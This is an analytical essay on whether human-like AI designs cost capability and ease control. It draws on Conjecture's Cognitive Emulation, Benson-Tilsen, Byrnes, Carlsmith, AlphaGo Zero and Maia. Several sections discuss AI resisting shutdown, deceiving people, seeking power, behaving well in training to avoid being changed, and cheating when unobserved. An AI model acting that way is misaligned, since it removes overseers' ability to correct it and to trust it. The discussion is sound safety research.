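# Human-like AI architectures: whether control costs capability, and whether superhuman intelligence needs a non-human design

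## What counts as a human-like architecture, and the two objections to it

A human-like AI architecture is a system design that resembles human thinking in some stated respect. Researchers have pursued such designs for decades, at first largely to understand the mind. *A Review of 40 Years of Cognitive Architecture Research* (2016) charts 84 "cognitive architectures", programs that combine functions such as memory, perception and planning in one system, and gives modelling the human mind as the field's ultimate goal. In *Demanding and Designing Aligned Cognitive Architectures*, Holtman (2021) uses the term more broadly, for the building blocks of anything that perceives and acts, including companies and governments. An architecture in this broader sense need not resemble human thinking, so a proposal has to specify what makes its design human-like.

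Human-like architectures interest AI safety researchers because people have long experience of predicting one another, so an AI that worked as people do might be easier to predict and correct. Ying, Collins and colleagues (2025) argue in *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines* that users could more easily form an accurate picture of such a system and anticipate its actions. Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues (2024) turn to the brain in *NeuroAI for AI Safety* partly because people already know how to deal with human-like intelligence. The AI company Conjecture proposed an engineering programme based on this idea in *Cognitive Emulation* (2023), which aims to build bounded systems that reason as people do.

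Any proposal to build AI with a human-like architecture faces two objections. The weak objection is that human-like designs are less capable than the best unrestricted designs with the same resources. The strong objection is that no human-like design can reach superhuman general intelligence, whatever resources it has. Evidence for one objection can have no bearing on the other. Explaining why requires some definitions.

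### Five levels of human-likeness

Human-like intelligence has no agreed definition, partly because people have different levels of analysis in mind, according to Ying and colleagues. They take these levels from David Marr, who proposed in 1982 that one can study any information-processing system by asking what problem it solves, what representations and procedures it uses, and what physical machinery carries them out. A machine can resemble people at one level but not at the others. For example, it might reach human-like judgements through internal representations that no person has.

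For judging a design proposal, five levels are more useful than three:

- Outward behaviour: the system responds as people do, including their mistakes, doubts and disagreements.
- Internal representations: it organises concepts as people do, so that a lion sits closer to a dog than to a banjo.
- Reasoning steps: it gets from question to answer by steps that a person would take.
- Learning algorithm: it acquires its abilities by the same rule as the brain.
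- Emulation of a brain: it reproduces the brain's own machinery, down to neurons and their connections.

Outward behaviour corresponds to Marr's question about what problem a system solves, brain emulation to his question about its machinery, and representations and reasoning steps to the question in between, about its procedure. Learning is a separate level because two systems could handle a question identically despite having learned to do so in quite different ways. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) points out that not all cognitive scientists accept Marr's scheme, and that neural networks make it harder to separate procedure from machinery.

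### Where today's language models stand

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, are the obvious case for applying the levels, because developers train them on vast amounts of human writing. *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) describes the training procedure. The model predicts the next token in a text, which is a word or part of a word, and training adjusts its billions of numerical parameters to improve the prediction. Further training makes it more likely to follow instructions and give answers that human raters prefer. "Reasoning" models also learn to write out intermediate steps before they answer.

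AI models' outward behaviour strongly resembles people's in some respects but not others, and it is easy to measure the wrong thing. Ying and colleagues distinguish human-level performance, scoring as well as people, from human-like performance, which also requires making errors and hesitating as people do. They gave 117 people questions from nine common AI benchmarks, and on average the answers matched the official ones only 69.7% of the time, so a model with a perfect score on those questions would not be answering as people do.

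A match in behaviour can also be shallow. Keller and Eisenmann recount a 2023 experiment in which Ullman gave GPT-3.5 a standard puzzle about false beliefs. Someone finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate", and the model has to work out what that person thinks is inside. GPT-3.5 could pass this test, but when Ullman made the bag transparent, its answer didn't account for the person being able to see the popcorn. Pi and colleagues found in 2025 that many such errors came from not connecting transparency with seeing, and that stating the connection explicitly fixed many of them. GPT-3.5 is now several generations old, so its failures are weak evidence about current models, but the experiment is still a good reason not to infer from human-like answers that a model works like a human internally.

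There is larger-scale evidence on internal representations. In *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in Large Language Models*, Studdiford, Rogers and colleagues (2025) asked 77 openly available models 35,000 questions each about which of two objects was more like a third. They used the answers to build a map of 128 concepts for each model, with similar concepts close together, and measured how well each map could be rotated and rescaled to fit one built from 4.7 million human judgements. Training models to follow instructions was the strongest predictor of a good fit. Fit also rose with scores on BIG-Bench Hard, a broad reasoning test (a correlation of 0.74). Yet GPT-5.4, which scored 90.9 on that test, had a less human-like map than some much weaker models. Because this is a single frontier model, it is only a hint that human-likeness stops rising with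 capability among the most capable models.

These maps come from answers, not from inside the models. Brain recordings offer a more direct comparison. *What Shapes Brain Alignment of Large Language Models during Dialogue?* (2026) notes that studies have consistently found the middle layers of language models particularly good at predicting people's brain activity as they take in language. This doesn't prove that models and brains process language identically, since two systems can carry overlapping information and use it differently.

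Models' reasoning steps only partly resemble people's. In *Cognitive Foundations for Reasoning and Their Manifestation in LLMs* (2025), Li, Kargupta and colleagues listed 28 elements of human reasoning, such as checking a result or working backwards from a goal. They looked for these in 192,000 reasoning traces from 18 models and in 1,346 transcripts of people thinking aloud. Nearly every element appeared in the models' reasoning, but in different places than in people's. Models most often started building a solution before setting out the problem. People's reasoning became incoherent when they went wrong, but the models' still read smoothly, which makes their errors harder to spot.

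The computation underneath a model's written steps can be stranger. In Goodfire's *a geometric calculator*, a study of how a model does addition, the model splits a sum into several smaller ones and solves them in parallel. For 6 + 8, it finds the remainders after division by 2, 5 and 10, which are 0, 4 and 4, and together these help determine the answer. Schoolchildren, by contrast, learn to add in columns and carry. Nobody programmed the remainder method. Anthropic, which develops Claude, explains in *Tracing the Thoughts of a Large Language Model* that models learn their own strategies in training and that its developers do not understand how models do most of what they do.

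Language models do not learn the way people do. Developers train a model by making small corrections to its parameters across trillions of words, far more than anyone could read in a lifetime. *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (2025) contrasts this large-scale training with the biological processes behind human cognition, and uses human thought only as a template for describing what models write. Joe Carlsmith, a researcher at Anthropic, said in a December 2025 talk on how human-like safe AI motivations need to be that training on human text still makes human concepts and personas available to a model. He also said that models are built, and process information, very differently from people.

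No language model is a whole brain emulation, which *A Case That Whole Brain Emulation Research Is Net Harmful* defines as a program that behaves "truly as a human" even over long timescales. Mineault and colleagues expect that safety work relying entirely on detailed biophysical simulation would take many years and use computing power very inefficiently. They also warn that a design that copies only the higher levels may leave out the properties of the brain that make people robust, because nobody knows which properties those are.

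### Capability, control and alignment

The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines capability as the tasks a system can perform and how competently it performs them under specific conditions. Control is people's ability to direct, limit, correct and stop a system, whatever its aims. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI similarly describes loss of control as people no longer being able to reliably "direct, modify, or shut down a model" (quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, 2025).

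Alignment means making a system's aims and conduct match what its developers or users intend, though usage varies a good deal. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026) finds that some writers use the term to mean little more than reliably carrying out tasks. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, treat alignment with the developer as sufficient but not necessary for control, because a perfectly aligned system stays controllable and enough safety measures might control a misaligned one.

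The first half of that depends on what the system is aligned to. Carlsmith describes an older picture of the goal in which an AI with perfect values takes over, does perfect things, and does not let anyone shut it down. Such a system would be aligned with human values but outside human control. Proposals for human-like AI mostly promise control, which good values alone would not provide.

Superhuman general intelligence is ability beyond the best human experts across nearly all cognitive tasks. This is a higher standard than artificial general intelligence, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines as equalling or surpassing human performance on all or almost all such tasks. It also requires breadth. Li and colleagues cite a 2026 OpenAI proof that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, can blow up. Such a proof puts a system beyond nearly every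 human expert in one area but doesn't show how it performs in others.

### The two objections, stated exactly

Let r be the resources available to a developer, including chips and their supporting infrastructure, data, time and skilled labour. Let C(r) be the highest capability that any design could reach with those resources, and H(r) the highest that a human-like design could reach. Treating capability as a single score is a simplification, because real systems are good at some things and bad at others. C(r) covers all designs, including human-like ones, so H(r) can never exceed C(r).

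The inequality covers all possible designs, including those nobody has built. If someone built a human-like system that beat every existing rival, that would show C(r) to be higher than anyone had thought. H(r) also depends on how human-like the design must be. Each extra requirement leaves fewer designs to choose from, so the best design when both human-like representations and human-like reasoning steps are required can do no better than the best design when only one is required.

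Here, "human-like" describes how a system works and leaves open how well it works. If it meant making human errors at human rates on every task, a human-like system would by definition not be superhuman, and the strong objection would be uninteresting. Ying and colleagues themselves say that reproducing human errors may be counterproductive in fields such as theorem proving.

The weak objection is about the size of the gap C(r) − H(r), the capability lost by requiring a human-like design, which cannot be negative. Researchers often call the capability lost to a safety measure an "alignment tax" or "safety tax", and they usually measure it on one model. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) defines it as the model's score on a set of general tests before safety training minus its score afterwards. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) also counts the method's added complexity as part of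 the tax.

Researchers disagree about how large the tax is. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) calls the loss inevitable, citing Lin and colleagues, who found that training on human feedback weakened translation and reading comprehension, and Huang and colleagues, who found larger losses where safety improved more. "Inevitable" seems too strong. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) concludes from a range of studies that researchers should measure the loss rather than assume it. *SAVeR²* (2026) defines the tax so that it is zero whenever reasoning does not get worse, and *Alignment Pretraining* reports that its method has only a marginal effect on general capabilities.

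Each of these figures compares one model before and after a particular treatment. None of them measures C(r) − H(r), the capability lost by requiring a human-like design, which is a comparison between the best designs in two families. A large tax may only reflect clumsy training, and even if the tax is zero, a quite different design could still have done far better.

Let S be the score at which a system counts as superhuman. The strong objection is that H(r) stays below S for every r. This counts against human-like designs in particular only if C(r) reaches S for some r, because otherwise no design of any kind could reach S.

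An example shows how the two claims differ. Suppose S is 100 and unrestricted designs score one point per unit of resources. In the first case, human-like designs score a quarter of a point per unit. In the second, they score the same as unrestricted designs up to 90 points, then stop improving.

| Resources r | C(r) | H(r), first world | H(r), second world |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 40 | 10 | 40 |
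| 80 | 80 | 20 | 80 |
| 100 | 100 | 25 | 90 |
| 400 | 400 | 100 | 90 |
| 800 | 800 | 200 | 90 |

In the first world, human-like designs become superhuman even though the gap is large and keeps growing. In the second, there is no gap up to 90 units, but human-like designs never become superhuman. A researcher who could only run tests at 40 and 80 units would wrongly pick the second world as the one where human-like designs become superhuman.

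Published arguments come close to the strong objection but do not quite make it. *OpenCog Hyperon* (2023), which describes a framework for general AI, treats a roughly human-like architecture as a viable route to human-level intelligence. It predicts that the framework's non-human parts will be the key to going radically further, with a degree of self-understanding that it considers inaccessible to the human brain's architecture. This is a forecast about one framework and does not prove a limit. *Cognitive Bias for Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (2012) claims more generally that no combination of non-universal cognitive functions will produce universal intelligence. Even if the argument is sound, it does not establish that H(r) stays below S, because a system could outdo the best experts at nearly everything people do without being universal.

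The two objections need different replies. To answer the weak one, a defender of human-like designs needs either measurements of the gap at the resource levels developers will actually use or an argument that the loss is worth accepting. That argument might rest on controllable capability, the part of a system's capability that its operators can reliably direct, correct and stop. Neither reply answers the strong objection. A single human-like design that reaches S at some r, or a convincing argument that one exists, would defeat it. Establishing it would take a reason for a limit that holds at every r, and disappointing test results cannot provide one. Even if the strong objection were defeated, the weak one could survive. In the first world of the example, a human-like system needs four times the resources of an unrestricted one to become superhuman, and a competitor who ignores the restriction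 gets there first.

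## Checking whether human-likeness makes an AI easier to control

A developer who restricts an AI to a human-like design gives up some capability in the hope of making the AI easier to control. If the design doesn't make it easier to control, even a small loss of capability is wasted. So it makes sense to check first whether the design improves control.

A human-like design could make an AI easier to control in two ways, which proposals often mix together. People might find the system familiar and predict it with the intuitions they use on one another. Or engineers might find it legible because they built it from steps they can read and check. Legibility doesn't require human-likeness. For example, engineers can check a program that sorts a million names, though no person would sort names that way. A proposal can therefore make an AI easier to control for reasons that have little to do with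 resembling people.

### How Cognitive Emulation is supposed to work

Conjecture's *Cognitive Emulation* (2023) relies on both familiarity and legibility. Its five-part proposal aims for a system with predictable limits, which Conjecture considers far easier to build than a general AI with trustworthy values.

The first is to emulate thought processes rather than neurons. A chess program of this kind would be "good at chess for the same reasons humans are good at chess", whereas conventional engines search through millions of positions. Only the reasoning steps need to resemble a human's. Each step could run on a neural network or on ordinary code, as long as it does what the human step would do and nothing unaccounted for happens in the background. Conjecture compares this to Rust, a programming language that rules out certain memory errors except where the programmer marks code as "unsafe",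 so anyone reading the program can see where the guarantee doesn't apply.

People who would trust a whole brain emulation reason that a faithful copy will act as the original person would. But they would understand the copy's workings no better than they understand the original's. Conjecture, by contrast, wants engineers to be able to understand the finished system.

The second part is to minimise "Magic", the company's word for computation that works without anyone knowing why. Most modern machine learning is Magic in this sense, and so is much of human intuition, which is a problem for the first part. A chess master often sees a good move without being able to say how, so a faithful emulation of the master's thinking would include a step that nobody can explain. Conjecture accepts that some Magic will remain, and asks builders to record where it is and why they needed it.

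Third, the builders keep the system's capability within the human range. Developers can't do this reliably with ordinary language models, because they don't know in advance which abilities a bigger model will have. People were still finding new abilities in GPT-3 long after its release. Engineers who understood every component could, in principle, predict what the whole system could do and notice if it was about to exceed human abilities.

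The fourth part is to rely on laws and institutions designed for people. Audits, contracts and criminal law all assume that the person involved has limited abilities. Conjecture's proposed test is that emulations should be able to replace the people in any arrangement without breaking it or drastically changing how it behaves. The company claims only that people know from long experience the range in which human minds work tolerably well. It doesn't claim that human minds are inherently safe, or that they would stay sane through 100,000 years of self-improvement.

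The last part is retargetability, meaning that people can apply themselves to fairly arbitrary goals. Employees do what they are paid to do, and speedrunners put enormous effort into finishing a video game slightly faster. Conjecture expects this flexibility to come naturally with human-like cognition, even if builders mostly leave out emotions, values and desires. This seems to me the weakest part of the proposal, because much of what people predict about one another depends on those things. For example, someone who leaves the house keys with a neighbour is relying more on the neighbour's conscience than on their reasoning.

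Conjecture's *An introduction to Cognitive Emulation* (2023) turns these aims into engineering rules. Builders assemble libraries of "macros", each of which automates a human-level task, instead of scaling up one model without limit. They avoid autonomous agents and keep a person involved. They split reasoning into explicit steps that users can read and edit, and give each step the most specialised model that can handle it. They don't train a single network to turn input directly into action, because nobody would understand the process that produced its goals. If this works, the main danger shifts from an AI with the wrong aims to a person with the wrong aims, and the company says the design does not solve misuse.

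Most of these rules would help control any AI. Small parts, limited autonomy and human supervision are useful even if no component reasons like a person. Human-like reasoning also helps when the supervisor has to judge whether a step is sensible, because people are better at judging steps they might have taken themselves.

The rules also limit the skill of each component without limiting what the components can do together. Ten thousand macros, each no better than a competent clerk, could get through a year of a large firm's paperwork in an afternoon. That would be too fast for auditors who can keep up with human clerks. To pass the swap test, a system needs limits on its speed and number of copies as well as on the skill of each component.

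### What Conjecture changed and what it built

Conjecture held back most technical details in 2023 because other companies were racing to build the most powerful AI they could. It said more in December 2024, when two of its founders published a five-phase plan, *A Roadmap for Cognitive Software and A Humanist Future of AI* (Leahy and Alfour, 2024). They treat AI as a software problem and want to be able to write "cognitive software", which would carry out the kind of instructions a manager could write on a sheet of paper and hand to an intern.

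Phase 1 is a platform called Tactics, on which a programmer can write and deploy a small AI program without managing servers or databases. Phase 2 is a programming language, CTAC, about halfway between ordinary code and prompts for a language model. It borrows from Ltac, a language for directing the proof-checking program Coq. In Ltac, a single keyword can try a step and restore the proof's earlier state if the step fails. Leahy and Alfour want similarly simple commands for AI, such as one that checks a program's recent execution record and halts the program until a person has looked.

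Phase 3 aims to cover more tasks without making any of them harder. It is modeled on Voyager, a system in which GPT-4 plays Minecraft by writing short programs, or "skills", that can call on earlier ones. Voyager therefore stores what it learns as code that people can read. They can review the code before it runs, monitor it while it runs, or study the record afterwards. But readable code can still become disorganized. Voyager's early skills included a sensible one for crafting a chest, while later ones included "mineFiveCoalOresV2". Leahy and Alfour see preventing this decay as the main problem of the phase.

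Phase 4 covers harder tasks, which require the underlying model to learn something new. The plan is to teach it one piece of knowledge at a time, check what it concluded from each, and undo anything unwanted. Ideally the builders would start from an "empty" language model, trained on patterns of reasoning but not on facts. Conjecture couldn't afford to train one, so it worked on adjusting existing models. It hoped, among other things, to keep a model from picking up human psychology from programmers' comments in code, so control would come partly from the system knowing less about people.

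Cognitive Emulation itself is Phase 5 of the roadmap. Human-like reasoning was the core of the 2023 proposal, but the roadmap makes it the end goal. Leahy and Alfour say, though, that they had already done a fair amount of work on it. The first four phases would improve control through readable code and careful testing, whether or not the result reasoned like a person. The roadmap also assumes that society chooses not to go straight for superintelligence. Leahy later told a critic that the programme was never meant to build general AI, only to stay below it, though the 2023 proposal had called it a slower path to general AI.

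The company did release Tactics and an early version of CTAC. In December 2024 Conjecture published tutorials on using Tactics to make a text-based game and a copy of the web game Infinite Craft. It later described Tactics on the product's page as "the foundation of Cognitive Emulation" and advertised for partners. In March 2026 Leahy announced that the company's work was drawing to a close and joined ControlAI, a nonprofit that campaigns to prevent extinction from superintelligence. A company can close for many reasons, so this is little evidence against the idea. But these products are tools for writing software with language models, and they don't test the central claim that a system built from parts people understand can reason as people do, at a human level.

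### Benson-Tilsen's dilemma

Even a successful emulation might be hard to control. In January 2023 the researcher Tsvi Benson-Tilsen argued that human-level AI is difficult to handle whether or not it works as people do. "Human-level" here roughly means artificial general intelligence, including the ability to do tasks that take a long time. To work as people do, an AI must share most of the underlying sources of human ability, which nobody yet understands well enough to write down. Getting angry or being slow at arithmetic is neither necessary nor sufficient. Benson-Tilsen grants that a real system could fall anywhere between human-like and not human-like at all.

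If an AI does share those sources, its developers can change things that nobody can change in a brain. They could give it room for more ideas, and because ideas combine, the benefit could grow faster than the number of ideas. A thousand ideas make about 500,000 possible pairs, and two thousand make about two million. If one mind acquired a productive habit of thought through long struggle, developers could copy that habit into ten thousand others. And an AI that doesn't age could get feedback on questions that take a person's whole career to answer, such as which lines of research eventually succeed. Benson-Tilsen concludes that such an AI would become much more capable with fairly little effort, and probably quickly.

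Now suppose that it doesn't share them. People usually understand one another by finding counterparts to each other's ideas in their own minds. A coffee cup means much the same to you as it does to me, so what you do with one makes sense to me. This works because the rest of our minds, which gives the idea its implications, is similar too. An alien mind might have something that looks like a familiar goal, but the rest of that mind might be so different that the goal leads to quite different actions.

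People could still learn an alien AI's habits by watching it, but Benson-Tilsen argues that this knowledge is shallow and fails when the situation changes. People can rely on something they don't explicitly understand only if the situation stays the same, or if they have the same thing in their own minds and can follow where it leads. The first condition fails for an AI that becomes very capable, because it will pass through many new situations, and the second fails if the AI is alien. Researchers could try to understand explicitly where its abilities come from, but this is already hard for human minds and is harder for a mind they can only study from outside.

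Benson-Tilsen allows that the argument may be wrong and suggests some possible exceptions. Law, negotiation and mathematical proof constrain what someone does regardless of how they think, so perhaps something similar could constrain an alien AI. There might also be a system that people can understand even though it lacks the sources of human ability, or one that is useful and safe even though nobody understands it.

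Cognitive Emulation tries to build a human-like system and prevent it from being scaled up. But its builders can only let a user limit the system; they can't make the next user keep the limit. Also, if nobody understands most of the sources of human ability, engineers can't assemble those sources from understood parts. They can either leave them out and get a system that falls short of human level at some tasks, or bring them in through a trained network, which also brings back the Magic.

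Intuitions about people also become a worse guide as scaling takes the system beyond the human range, because nobody has experience of a human mind with a thousand times the usual number of ideas. The weakest point in Benson-Tilsen's argument is probably the claim that scaling would be easy. It is a conjecture about mechanisms that nobody has identified, and they might work badly when enlarged.

### Whether a brain-like AI would have human motives

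The dilemma is about ability, but an AI could share the sources of human ability without sharing human motives. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies the brain, argues in *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety* (2022) that developers would get such an AI by default. He divides the brain into two systems. The larger, which includes the cortex, learns nearly everything from scratch during a person's life. The smaller, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, contains innate circuits that produce drives such as hunger and send the signals that train the larger system. The smaller system supplies the reward, in the sense used in reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and error to get more of it.

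AI developers have a strong incentive to copy the learning system, because it produces the capability. But they would have to write the reward themselves, because nobody understands the innate circuits behind compassion or guilt well enough to reproduce them. Developers would probably reward something simpler, such as profit or a user's approval. The AI could then learn as a person does without wanting anything a decent person wants. If it planned well, it would also have a reason to resist shutdown, since it could not achieve its goals once it was off.

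Byrnes doesn't find today's language models very reassuring. Training on human text gives them human habits directly, including decent ones. Brains learn differently, and a child who watches an adult usually copies only what seems worth copying. An AI that got its abilities from reinforcement learning would not inherit human habits just by observing people. On this view, more reinforcement learning could wear away the human-likeness that language models get from imitation.

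Jilk, Herd and colleagues (2017) are more hopeful in *Anthropomorphic Reasoning about Neuromorphic AGI Safety*. They argue that if engineers build an AI by imitating the essential computations of human cognition, it is appropriate to reason about its behaviour as we do about people's, which would be a mistake with other kinds of AI. They also suggest that the drives that make people seek company may be essential for developing human cognitive abilities. If so, developers who wanted those abilities would have to include the drives, and safety researchers could build on them.

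The disagreement is largely about whether human-like intelligence comes with social motives. Some highly capable people have very little empathy, which suggests that a mind can do without at least some of these motives. But those people grew up among others and learned from them, so they don't show that a mind could develop with no social motives at all. Byrnes does consider building human-like social instincts into an AI a promising research direction, but researchers would first have to find out how the instincts work.

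Conjecture hoped to leave desires out altogether, but Minai (2025) argues in *Bounded Alignment* that any generally intelligent agent needs drives of its own, starting with self-preservation, because without them it could not cope in a changing and hazardous world. This is plausible for an animal, which nobody supervises, but less obvious for software that carries out one task at a time and then stops, which is roughly what Conjecture had in mind.

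### Whether alien motives are dangerous

Human-likeness would matter less if an AI with alien motives could still be safe. In an essay written shortly before he joined Anthropic, Carlsmith makes a case that it could be. The essay responds to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that current methods produce AIs with a tangle of strange drives that happened to lead to high scores in training, and that a superhuman AI would reshape the world to suit those drives, with catastrophic results for people.

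Carlsmith accepts that an AI's motives may well turn out alien and, for the sake of argument, that an AI pursuing slightly wrong long-term goals as hard as possible would leave a world of almost no value to people. But he thinks developers should aim instead for an AI that follows instructions safely, meaning that it doesn't resist shutdown, seize power or otherwise go rogue. In his view, such an AI needs to be unwilling to do certain things, but it doesn't need to share our idea of a good future.

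That leaves more room for error, because the AI's unwillingness only has to hold in the dangerous situations it meets, and it doesn't have to rest on human concepts. Carlsmith compares this to image recognition. Small alterations that would never fool a person can fool an image classifier, which suggests that it processes images differently from us, but classifiers are still reliable enough for practical use.

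He breaks an AI's incentives into four parts: how content it is with its best permitted option, how averse it is to the means of going rogue, how much it fears a failed attempt, and how much it wants the power that success would bring. Alien long-term goals are a problem mainly because they increase the desire for power, but the other three parts can still hold the AI back.

Carlsmith's evidence comes from current models. Early in training, they learn what honesty and helpfulness mean, and their good behaviour carries over fairly well to situations the training didn't cover. When they have deceived people or resisted shutdown, it has mostly been for reasons a person can recognise, such as finishing a task. Carlsmith complains that pessimists count bad incidents as evidence but not their absence. He also acknowledges weaknesses in his own case. Researchers who look inside models tend to report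 the parts they can make sense of, so recognisable concepts are overrepresented in their findings. Some of the written model reasoning that Apollo Research and OpenAI published in their work on scheming also gave him a creepy sense of an alien mind.

Carlsmith also concedes several limits. An AI with some long-term goals might look for the closest plan that its scruples allow, such as misleading people with carefully chosen truths if it refuses to lie. An AI might behave well during training only to avoid being changed. And developers may have to get its behaviour right in a new kind of situation on the first attempt, when failure would be disastrous. He says alien motives make these last two problems harder, because people can't easily predict how those motives will apply. For AIs smarter than people, he calls it extremely dangerous to rely on alien drives to make them turn down power, and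 he wants to use earlier systems to help get out of that position quickly.

Carlsmith is much more optimistic than Benson-Tilsen, but both expect human-likeness to matter most in unfamiliar situations. Ordinary testing may provide most of the control operators need over a moderately capable system doing routine work, and giving up a lot of capability to make such a system human-like would be hard to justify.

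### The objection that people are hard to control too

People lie, hide their motives and resist correction, so making an AI more like them may not make it easier to control. Carlsmith points out that people generally resist death and brainwashing, the human equivalents of being shut down and having one's values modified. A very faithful copy of a person would presumably resist them too. Even Conjecture says only that people are "sorta, kinda, sometimes" willing to accept correction.

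Minai argues that the autonomy, creativity and continual learning that make an agent useful also enable it to deceive and disobey. He thinks the most anyone can expect is what he calls bounded alignment, in which the agent's behaviour is almost always acceptable to almost everyone it affects, as with well-behaved people and trained animals. He thinks even a robot waiter would need all the abilities that make an agent risky. That seems too strong, since language models already do plenty of useful work without learning continually on the job.

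Societies can control people without reading their minds because each person is limited. A dishonest accountant can only work so many hours, can't make copies of themselves, and has colleagues who are about as clever and may notice the dishonesty. Familiarity helps those colleagues know what to look for. A human-like AI with similar limits could be easier to control than the accountant, because its operators can record everything it does, pause it, restore an earlier version, and run the same test on it a thousand times.

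Without those limits, the objection is much stronger. Minai warns that an AI could out-think people and keep learning for far longer than a human lifetime, until little of its original good behaviour remained. Copying is also a problem, because a thousand copies of one AI share the same flaws and may all fail in the same situation, whereas a company with a thousand accountants can expect most of them to be honest. "Almost always acceptable" is a poor standard for a system that runs in many places at once, even if it is tolerable for an individual who can do only limited damage.

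### Telling real human-likeness from imitation

Human-like answers alone are weak evidence, so testers should put the system in unfamiliar situations. Before each trial, people who know the design but haven't seen the results predict what the system will do. They also make predictions for an equally capable system without the human-like design. If their predictions are no better for the human-like system, its design isn't helping them predict its behavior. The situations should include small changes that would matter to a person, such as making the bag transparent in a test where someone sees a bag of popcorn labeled "chocolate".

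If a system is supposed to reason in human steps, testers can change one of the intermediate steps. If the system depends on that step, its answer should change as a person's would. If the answer stays the same, the system may have reached it by a different method from the one it wrote out. For example, a model could add by finding remainders but still write out a column sum.

A program's code can be readable even when important steps happen inside a language model, where the reader can't follow them. To show how simple Tactics is, Leahy and Alfour give a one-line program that prompts a language model to "give me a random fluffy mammal". Anyone can read the line, but it doesn't show how the model chooses the animal. The same could be true of a program with a thousand readable lines. Developers of a legible system should also be able to list the steps they can't explain and say how much of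 its ability the system would lose without them.

Developers who say their system stays within human limits should write down beforehand what it can't do, then give outsiders time and tools to prove them wrong. The swap test is useful here as long as the system runs at the speed and in the numbers its owners intend to use, because a single copy working at a clerk's pace will pass too easily.

Anyone who claims that an AI has human-like motives should explain where those motives came from. Developers might have copied them from human text, written them into a reward, or modelled them on brain circuits. Copying them from text is the easiest method, but if Byrnes is right, motives acquired this way are also the most easily lost. Testers should therefore check them again after every round of reinforcement learning, especially in situations where the system could gain by cheating and has reason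 to think nobody is watching.

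## Measuring the capability cost in games and vision

Even if a human-like design makes an AI easier to control, developers will want to know how much capability they lose by choosing it. Games are a convenient place to find out. Wins and losses measure a program's strength, and records of millions of human games let researchers count how often the program picks the move a person picked. Image recognition allows similar comparisons. Most of this evidence concerns outward behaviour or internal representations, so it bears only indirectly on proposals such as Cognitive Emulation, which restrict the AI's reasoning steps.

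### What "The Bitter Lesson" shows

The best-known argument that human-like designs lose a lot of capability is Rich Sutton's essay *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). Sutton, a reinforcement learning researcher, argues that general methods that can use more computing power, mainly search and learning, overtake programs with human knowledge built in. This happens because computing power keeps getting cheaper, so vastly more of it is available soon after a typical project ends. He argues that most AI researchers instead work as if their computing power were fixed, in which case building in human knowledge would be one of the only ways to improve a program.

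Sutton gives four examples. The program that beat world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to capture how people understand chess. The same thing happened in Go about 20 years later. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat programs that used knowledge of words, speech sounds and the human vocal tract. In computer vision, networks that learn from data replaced methods that looked for edges and simple shapes.

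If this pattern holds, the gap between C(r) and H(r) is small at first and grows with r, where C(r) is the best that any design can do with resources r and H(r) is the best that a human-like design can do with them. Sutton also says that built-in knowledge eventually "plateaus". That would make H(r) level off, which is close to the strong objection.

The essay is a history of four fields, though, not a controlled comparison. Nobody gave the knowledge-based chess programs the same hardware and years of work. Sutton also objects specifically to knowledge that researchers write in by hand, not to human-likeness in general. A network that learns from human games or human text uses one of the general methods he recommends. He even wants AI agents that "can discover like we can", which would make them human-like in how they learn.

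So the lesson is a good reason to doubt a library of human reasoning steps that engineers assemble by hand, as in Conjecture's proposal. A chess program built this way would have to do without massive search, so it couldn't make much use of extra computing power. The lesson is a much weaker reason to doubt human-likeness that a system learns.

### Learning Go from people or from scratch

In 2017 the AI company DeepMind made a more direct comparison. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, describes AlphaGo Zero, a program that started with only the rules of Go and learned by playing itself. Its neural network takes a board position, assigns each possible move a probability and estimates who will win. Monte Carlo tree search then explores the more promising continuations and usually finds better moves than the network would have chosen alone.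 Training teaches the network to predict the search's move choices and the winner of each game. The improved network makes the next search stronger, and the process repeats.

DeepMind also trained a network with the same architecture to predict moves in human games, played mostly by amateurs, and tested both networks on a separate set of professional games. The human-trained network picked the professional's move 54.3% of the time, and the self-taught one 49.0% after three days of training. But the self-taught player was much stronger, and overtook the human-trained one within the first 24 hours.

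The difference in human-likeness is surprisingly small. AlphaGo Zero, which was trained without human games, still chose the same move as professionals about half the time, presumably because much of what professionals do is good Go. It rediscovered several of their standard corner sequences, and later favored variations that nobody had known. A larger version, trained for 40 days, was stronger and matched professionals' moves more often, 51.3% of the time, so greater strength didn't always make play less human-like. The two versions differed in size as well as training time, so it isn't clear which of these made the larger one more human-like.

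The experiment probably overstates how much capability is lost by learning from people, because the human-trained network was trained only to copy moves and got no feedback on which of its own moves worked. A better comparison at the top level is AlphaGo Master, which used the same learning algorithm and architecture as AlphaGo Zero but started from human games and used some handcrafted features. Master beat leading professionals 60 to 0 online, then lost to AlphaGo Zero by 89 games to 11. Starting from human play therefore left Master well behind the best program in the world, but didn't stop it from becoming superhuman. Because Master then trained by self-play, with nothing to keep it close to human moves, its results don't show how much capability a program would lose by staying human-like.

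### Chess programs that play like people

*Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg, 2020) describes Maia, a family of chess programs designed to play like humans. Maia uses the same type of network as Leela, an open-source program modelled on DeepMind's self-taught chess player AlphaZero, but is trained to predict human moves. Each of its nine versions learned from 12 million online games between players of similar skill. The best version matched 52.9% of human moves, compared with at most 46.0% for Leela and 41.1% for Stockfish, the leading conventional engine.

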